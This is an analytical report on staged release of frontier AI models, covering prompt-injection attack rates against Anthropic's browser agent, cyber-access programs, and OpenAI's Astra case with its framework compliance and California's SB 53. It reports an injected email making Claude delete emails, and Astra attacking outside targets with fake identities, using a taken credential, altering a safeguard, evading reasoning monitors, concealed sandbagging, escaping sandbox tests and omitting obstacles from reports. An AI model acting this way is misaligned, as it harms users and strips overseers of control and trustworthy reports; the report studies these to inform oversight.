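| Users | Only security teams that have proved who they are | Misuse by strangers | Mistakes and hijacking, which also affect honest users; stolen accounts |
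| Capability | Everyone can have bugs fixed, but only vetted teams can get working attacks | Severe misuse by the general public | Jailbreaks; harm that needs only ordinary abilities |
| Tool permissions | Read-only access to repositories first, live systems later | Mistakes, hijacking and misaligned action | Harmful instructions that a person carries out |
| Volume | 1,000 customers with a daily cap on runs | Widespread harm before the company notices a fault | A single severe incident |

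Volume limits help with almost any fault that takes time to discover. If a fault harms the user in one session in 10,000 and the company takes three days to notice it, a product with 2,000 sessions a day will probably harm nobody in that time, while a product with a million sessions a day will harm about 300 users.

It is also better to relax one limit at a time. If the company adds 10,000 customers and write access in the same week and failures then rise, it won't know which change to reverse.

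### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI gave the practice its name with GPT-2, a model that wrote passages of text. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It released a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million-parameter version in August. It planned to release the full model a few months later, but wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change the plan. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

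OpenAI staged the release by capability, using model size as a rough measure. If evidence of misuse had emerged, OpenAI could have withheld the next model but could not have recalled the previous one, because its weights were already public.

Other developers released larger language models before November, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the original decision a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The delay lasted nine months at most, and because competitors' models were already out, the last part of it did little to keep the capability from people who would misuse it.

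### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic had more control over its browser agent, because the model ran on servers the company could shut off. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first release to outside users, in August 2025, when Anthropic offered a browser extension to 1,000 Max plan subscribers. The extension let Claude click buttons and fill in forms for the user, and any page Claude read could expose it to prompt injection.

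Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. Before Anthropic added its defenses, one email that claimed to come from a security team got Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites and some other categories of site, and asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical. It wanted the attack success rate "much closer to zero" before it widened access.

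Willison (2025) called an 11.2 percent attack success rate catastrophic and had trouble imagining that such an agent was a good idea without completely reliable protection. The rate was measured in an optional mode in which Claude acted without asking about most steps, so the default setting was probably safer. Most sessions also contain no attack. If one session in 10,000 did, 1,000 users who each ran three sessions a day would have about one hijacking a month at that rate, while a million sessions a day would lead to about 11 a day. The same rate could therefore be tolerable in a small pilot and unacceptable in a general release, so Willison's objection is a good argument against skipping stages but a weaker one against the pilot.

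In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published by the company, reports an attack success rate of about 1 percent against an automated attacker allowed 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic said this was still a "meaningful risk".

The extension reached all paid plans in 2026. By then no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, so the company replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that with all safeguards running, none of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

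The harder test also casts doubt on the November decision. Even with the strongest safeguards available in November, 16.7 percent of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, the model Anthropic had highlighted then. The test settings differed somewhat, but a system that had seemed about 99 percent resistant was much more vulnerable to better attackers. A company that bases wider access on an attack success rate should therefore update the attacks before each stage.

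With the general release, Anthropic also let Claude approve actions that it judged safe, unless the user turned this off. Because the company relaxed its limits on access and autonomy at the same time, it will be harder to tell which change was responsible if hijackings rise.

### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos

Anthropic began much more cautiously with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Partners could use the model through an API from the start,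 which shows that an API release can come early if the company restricts who can use it.

Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, June 2, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before it received the model. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

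The company required "far stronger safeguards" for a general release and believed no AI developer yet had them. It then built the Fable models, with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. By November 2026, paying customers could use Fable 5.2, while vetted security and biology organizations could use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards. On one science benchmark where Fable's safeguards sometimes intervened, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, so the restrictions reduced performance only slightly on those tasks.

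Anthropic had moved from limiting who could use the model to limiting what it could be used for, which let far more people benefit. But the public product now contains the dangerous abilities, and a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards could give an outsider access to them. In April, an outsider would have needed a partner's account or a stolen copy of the weights to get that access.

### OpenAI's trusted access for defenders

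OpenAI gave more people access sooner. In February 2026 it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can come from its owner or an attacker, so filters that stop the attacker also obstruct the owner. To reduce this problem, the program would place fewer restrictions on users who verified their identity.

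By April OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused less security work, and at first offered it only to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described two levels of special access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red provides a model trained for advanced security work.

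OpenAI measured how often the models completed advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5 percent with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while the specialized model completed 95.0 percent with Red access. Blue adds so little because Sol's training still makes it refuse these requests. The results suggest that a mistake in vetting someone for Red would be far more dangerous than the same mistake for Blue. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday work such as reviewing code.

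Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's program with Anthropic's, which then served about 40 organizations. OpenAI thinks it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company also opposed limiting such systems to a small group of approved partners.

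This is the main fairness objection to vetting, and it has some merit. Large firms have the staff to apply, the contacts to be invited and the security controls to qualify. Anthropic could reply that repairing one widely used product protects millions of people who never use the model. That justifies starting with major software makers, but it doesn't help a town water utility that runs old software of its own. In September, OpenAI responded with a $1 billion program of subsidized access, training and technical help that gives priority to defenders such as water utilities, local governments and community banks (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). By then, 2,000 organizations and workspaces had Daybreak access.

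Wider access makes it more likely that someone dangerous gets in. Suppose one in 1,000 people who pass vetting is dangerous. The chance of admitting at least one is about 5 percent with 50 users and over 99 percent with 5,000. In the larger group, the company should expect about five. An identity check also can't establish what a person will do later, so a large program depends on controls after admission. OpenAI monitors use, restricts what users may do and has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. It has also warned that it may limit permissive models in settings where it keeps no record of requests. Anthropic retains data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

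### What should open the next stage

A clean record is the most obvious reason to widen access, but as with the engineers' early use, it only puts an upper limit on the rate of serious incidents. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent sessions all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean sessions, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. At a million sessions a day, that could still mean 1,000 incidents daily.

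One incident in those 3,000 sessions would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630. If the company's monitors catch only half of the incidents, the upper limit is 1 in 500 even when they detect none in 3,000 sessions.

The rule can also help a company choose the size of the next stage. If a stage passes without an incident, the upper limit for a stage with ten times as many sessions is about 30 incidents, however large the first stage was. The company can then ask whether it would accept that many. It might accept 30 deleted test branches that engineers can restore, but it would not accept even one attack on a hospital. For harms that severe, no pilot of practical length can provide enough evidence, so the company has to rely on adversarial tests and on limits to what the agent can do.

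Staged release assumes that early users resemble later ones. Trusted testers are often as unrepresentative as employees, and attackers have little reason to target a product with 1,000 users. Anthropic sensibly kept safety-critical setups out of its browser pilot, so it could not learn from the pilot how the agent would behave in them.

Companies rarely state their conditions for the next stage as numbers. Anthropic wanted attack rates much closer to zero for its browser agent and far stronger safeguards for Mythos. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says OpenAI expected access to broaden as verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring improved. These conditions cover the right subjects, but an outsider can't tell when a company has met them, and a manager under pressure to launch can easily decide that it has.

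A medical pilot in Utah has more specific stages. Since October 5, 2026, the state has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review decisions after they are made, and then they check a weekly sample.

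By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 patients rules out only error rates above about 3 percent, and finding none in 500 rules out rates above 0.6 percent. That may be enough for a system that can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The reported thresholds specify only numbers of patients, so a complete rule would also need to specify how many errors stop the expansion.

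An AI company could write similar conditions for the coding agent. To go from 1,000 customers to 10,000, it might require:

- 30,000 sessions with no serious incident, which 1,000 customers running three sessions a day would complete in ten days
- monitors that catch at least 90 percent of the harmful runs that testers stage during that period
- a new round of attacks by outside testers, with a maximum success rate fixed in advance
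- a drill in which staff stop every running session within a minute

The company should also say what would send the agent back to the earlier stage. Otherwise, staff have to decide during an incident whether to take a feature away from paying customers. Setting the thresholds before the results arrive matters more than their exact values.

### Whether defenders used the head start

Restricted release is meant to give defenders time as well as to find failures. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available. This approach works only if the restriction delays attackers and defenders repair their systems during the delay.

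Competitors limit how long the delay can last. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that by September 1, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full cyber capabilities. As with GPT-2, one company's caution can't keep a capability scarce for long. This weakens the case for a long restriction but makes a short head start more valuable if defenders can use it.

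Companies that repaired their own software used the time to find and fix many flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a slightly older version with an earlier Claude model.

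Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scans it, reports flaws to the maintainers and keeps a public record. The table combines the company's May figures with later counts from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
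|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June, all flaws | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November, all flaws | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The November count comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck. The review adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes. It also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is. Most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about.

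Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure in May. Maintainers were still within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some had made repairs without announcing them, and many had more reports than they could handle. By November, the first reason mostly no longer applies, at least to the flaws reported in spring. The second still does, especially to commercial software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The true number of fixes is therefore higher, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its account, and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

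A shortage of people to check and repair flaws seems to be a bigger obstacle than limited access to the strongest model. By October, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. By contrast, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to these companies repairing their own code.

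AI can write patches too, but skilled reviewers are still needed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, both with trusted access, to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, which is dangerous because maintainers may stop investigating the flaw. Six difficult cases can't establish how the models would do on routine flaws.

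A head start can backfire if repairs lag too far behind. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic warns that models like Mythos reduce the time and cost of exploiting it. Users who install the patch late are then more exposed than before. At launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. It has since partnered with a foundation that helps maintainers handle reports, and in June it planned to shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them. Its open-source scanning service, launched in October, may work against that aim. VulnCheck argues that the service leaves maintainers to check its findings, and notes that the widely used curl project did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

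## A full case: OpenAI's Astra, August to November 2026

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level, so the company had to apply rules it had never used before. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it began to suspect that the model had crossed the cybersecurity threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused Astra work that missed its new security controls; monitored all agentic use |
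| August 18 | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that training run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Began the release under the name GPT-6 Astra |
| September 29 | Launched always-on agents that run on Astra |
| October | Did not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned |
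| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Acting on a suspicion

OpenAI announced its suspicion the day after forming it. It isolated and monitored Astra's work and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It also introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more employees could use an Astra model as a coding agent.

OpenAI may have been the first frontier company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

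### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks testing its suspicion. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It combines a model's results from five attempts at each flaw. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra's training data included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then exploited a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time on this set, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, succeeded 5.5 percent of the time. During the test,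 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

The drop from 100 to 31.5 percent probably exaggerates the effect of contamination, because the two scores are calculated differently. ExploitBench gives partial credit, and one success in five attempts earns full marks. The 31.5 percent is apparently an average over attempts, since 31.5 percent of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. A model with a 31.5 percent chance of success on each flaw would succeed on about 85 percent of them at least once in five independent attempts. The share would be lower if Astra succeeded mostly on the same few flaws.

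OpenAI notes that its charts show Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which loosens the safeguards for approved defenders. Customers with the default product should expect it to refuse much of this work. Those refusals don't weaken the case for the designation, because the threshold concerns what the model can do. The charts may even understate Astra's ability, since it still refuses some advanced requests from Blue users.

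The expert assessments matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's security experts had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and build working attacks on them. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a task. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

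Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it did so in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

It is debatable whether this was enough to meet the definition of Critical. One of the two ways to meet the definition requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, and OpenAI's experts described two targets. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. But Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest earlier release. Some of those successes used previously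 unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", but a strict reader could have placed Astra just below the Critical threshold. OpenAI was right to rate it Critical, because a mistaken Critical rating mostly causes delay and inconvenience.

OpenAI also tested containment with 22 challenges built from software similar to what it uses in its own sandboxes and network filters. GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one and Astra broke through ten. The result suggests that a sandbox that contained an earlier model may fail to contain a newer one, although OpenAI has further layers of protection behind this software.

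### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against attackers who might use Astra and against unauthorized actions by Astra itself. The table compares the two models on some of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ran all but the last test without the product's other safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak requests for cyberattack help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 56% | 0% |
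| Tried to get around a refusal by the reviewing agent | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misaligned actions in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The jailbreak comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI's attack models wrote the requests to defeat earlier models. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Astra's classifiers and account checks are meant to catch many of the requests that the model fails to refuse.

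Four private testing organizations attacked the model with its safeguards in place, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks. OpenAI says it added protections against them.

The planted-target test, called a honeypot, recreated some of the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the suite of security tests that the agents in that incident had been working on, and placed a second target in the surrounding infrastructure. A model that couldn't solve its task could cheat by attacking that target. Astra never attacked it, and solved 1.3 percent of the tasks legitimately. But the test used only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

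AISI tested Astra on simulated, difficult security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, such as open-source projects, and in some cases it created fake identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only two of 500 runs.

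The clearer instruction removed about 97 percent of the violations, so anyone who deploys an agent like this should write down its limits. One violation in 250 runs is still a lot for a model that can break into browsers. AISI could not tell how much the behavior depended on Astra's frequent suspicion that the environment was a simulation.

The simulated coding tasks give a better idea of ordinary use. Astra took a serious misaligned action in about one task in 1,600, roughly half as often as Sol. In one case, when asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that restricted what could go into the live system. Both actions helped with the assigned task, which is typical of the overeagerness companies see in coding agents.

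### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra writes less of it. AISI estimated that without any written reasoning, Astra could solve math problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person under four minutes.

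Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules there, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 61 percent of the time and Sol 16 percent. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the honeypot and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote less, and some of its attacks got past that monitor even though nobody had asked it to hide them. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack.

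The sandbagging results are more worrying. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning detected fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

This makes Astra's other capability ratings less certain. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and both ratings assume it tried its best. But OpenAI had to instruct the model to hide its ability, and its perfect score on ExploitBench suggests it wasn't concealing its cyber skills.

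OpenAI released Astra anyway. It regards good alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Most of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from tests, which weakens this argument because Astra often recognizes when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Apollo saw little misbehavior but did not consider this substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

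OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its ability to monitor these models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI has also said it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not specify the limit.

### Who got access, and what it cost them

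OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak program, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow within days. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the "alpha testers" with full cyber capabilities included the US government and companies in the trusted access program. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", a condition that outsiders can't check.

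With default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, versus 92 percent with Blue access. Defenders often need these demonstrations to decide what to fix first. Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring for misaligned actions to all customer work in which Astra uses tools. The monitor can pause or end a session, but it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be over before it responds. Some API requests carry nothing that links one step to the next. For those, OpenAI can send an alert but cannot reconstruct the whole run or pause it automatically, so developers who build agents this way need their own stop control.

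OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks unrelated to security. Users may be able to review the action and continue in ChatGPT and Codex, but the task stops if it is running through the API. OpenAI also acknowledged that its access limits would hinder some organizations trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

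Hugging Face had already run into this problem in July. Forlini reports that the company tried to use Anthropic's models to defend against the attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Cautious safeguards can therefore lead defenders to switch to other models during an attack.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI instead paused only some of its work on Astra, and restarted its largest training run four days before it designated the model Critical.

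On a strict reading, OpenAI broke its rule. The company had treated earlier models as High when it could not rule out that level, and the same approach would have made Astra Critical on August 7. OpenAI should then have stopped all development of the model until it had a Critical standard. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly summarizes Critical as "do not train further" and adds that the company should ideally go back to an earlier checkpoint.

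The required halt would have lasted no time if the duty to halt applied only once OpenAI had found that a model was Critical, as OpenAI could argue. OpenAI announced that finding for Astra on September 1 and declared the model's safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. Under this reading, a company could always avoid a halt by delaying the designation until its safeguards were ready. Axios also presented the August slowdown as something the framework required.

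The word "specified" gives OpenAI a better defense. By August 7, OpenAI had security requirements definite enough to determine which Astra work could continue. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the halt could end almost immediately, and OpenAI's pauses went further than the text required.

However, the framework calls for safeguards as well as security controls. The September 1 announcement describes the safeguards a model like Astra needs mostly as aims, such as robustly preventing attackers from using it against hardened systems. OpenAI judged Astra by whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same test it uses for High. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that this phrase could apply to any level of dangerous capability. Astra's release supports that objection, because OpenAI applied much stronger safeguards without publishing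 a separate standard for them.

Whether restarting the run breached the halt also depends on what "development" means. The restarted run was apparently for future versions of Astra, and TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reports that Altman announced the end of Astra's own training shortly before the release. If the halt covers only the model that crossed the threshold, the restart did not breach it. But that would be a strange rule, since the next version is likely to be more capable and may be more dangerous.

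OpenAI has a stronger case under the framework's separate rule on minimizing risk during development because it restricted work that lacked adequate isolation and monitored the work that continued. A complete halt would also have stopped any training meant to make Astra safer.

OpenAI seems to have served the purpose of the rule but probably did not follow its wording. The rule called for a complete halt until a standard existed, and neither the September announcement nor the system card identifies one. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the standard it used and the date of its adoption.

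### The same weights in an always-on agent

Less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI put Astra's weights into Dots, a product with far more autonomy. Dots are agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. They handle recurring work, follow up by email, text message and Slack, and can delegate tasks to subagents. A rule triggered only by new model versions would not have applied to this change, but OpenAI prepared a new Safeguards Report and ran new tests.

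OpenAI repeated several alignment tests with simulated time limits from four minutes to a year, and found little difference. It also gave the agents a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without anyone saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6 percent of runs with seven tasks and 19.7 percent of runs with twelve. OpenAI saw no severe violations in either.

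If every task had carried the same independent risk, the longer series should have produced violations in only about 14 percent of runs. The risk per task may therefore grow as an agent's history gets longer, although differences between the tasks could also explain the result. A company that tests an always-on agent one task at a time would miss this effect.

For cyber capability, OpenAI relied on the results it already had for Astra. Dots may be able to do more with their extra time and tools, but Critical is the highest level in the framework, so a better score could not have changed the rating. The framework has no threshold above Critical to indicate when a more capable agent needs stronger protection.

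### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

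This decision is better evidence of restraint than the August slowdown, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over how the model behaved. The model's capability level alone would not explain the decision, since OpenAI had already released a Critical model. Version 2 sets no pass mark for alignment tests, so the decision depended on standards outside the published framework. Those standards worked in this case, but outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or what score would have been enough.

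OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

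Monitoring became harder again in some respects. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Two months earlier, OpenAI had promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit, but it never said what the limit was, so nobody outside the company can judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within it.

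## How outsiders and the law check compliance

Outsiders can check some of a company's promises without its help. They can see whether it published test results with a release, compare two versions of its framework, or try to jailbreak the public product. But they can't rerun the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, or see how employees use a model before release. To check these things, they depend on the documents the company provides and the few assessors it lets in.

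### The documents to ask for

A regulator, a large customer or an outside assessor could ask for a document at each step.

| Step | Document to ask for | What it should contain | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to reassess | Record of the decision, with a name and date | The last assessed configuration, the proposed one, and why the old results do or don't still apply | Generally not |
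| Testing | Full test report (OpenAI's Capabilities Report) | Scaffolds, tools, token budgets, number of attempts, signs of sandbagging, safety margin | In part, through system cards and model cards |
| Choosing safeguards | Safeguards Report or safety case | Each route to harm, the safeguards against it, their measured performance and the remaining risk | Mostly as summaries; Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, with redactions |
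| Approval | Decision and the advice behind it | Who decided, what risk they accepted and who disagreed | OpenAI commits to giving its reasons for major deployments |
| Moving to the next stage | Conditions written before the current stage began | Results that allow wider access, and results that reverse it | Rarely as numbers |

The first and last documents are the hardest to get, but they matter most for an agent that gains tools between releases. A system card describes the tests run before launch, so if the developer adds a browser three months later, the card won't show who decided that no new tests were needed.

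Voluntary questionnaires are a weak way to check compliance. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked companies what safety testing they required before broad internal use. OpenAI cited its rule for models at its Critical level and said it had no such models. It didn't give a testing requirement for models below that level.

### California's transparency law

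The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, made some of this disclosure mandatory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing its thresholds, its safeguards and how it manages internal use.

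A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides what qualifies, so two companies could lawfully use different criteria. Deploying the coding agent with weights from a new frontier training run would require a report. Adding a browser, a 24-hour time limit or twenty parallel copies probably would not, because these change the product around the model. Use by employees, or by outsiders who mainly evaluate the model or help develop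 it, doesn't count as deployment.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements in late amendments.

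Autonomy is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that caused damage on this scale would meet the definition if the coding agent acted alone, but might not if a criminal closely supervised it. OpenAI would rate the agent High in either case.

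Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Most types of incident qualify only if they cause actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

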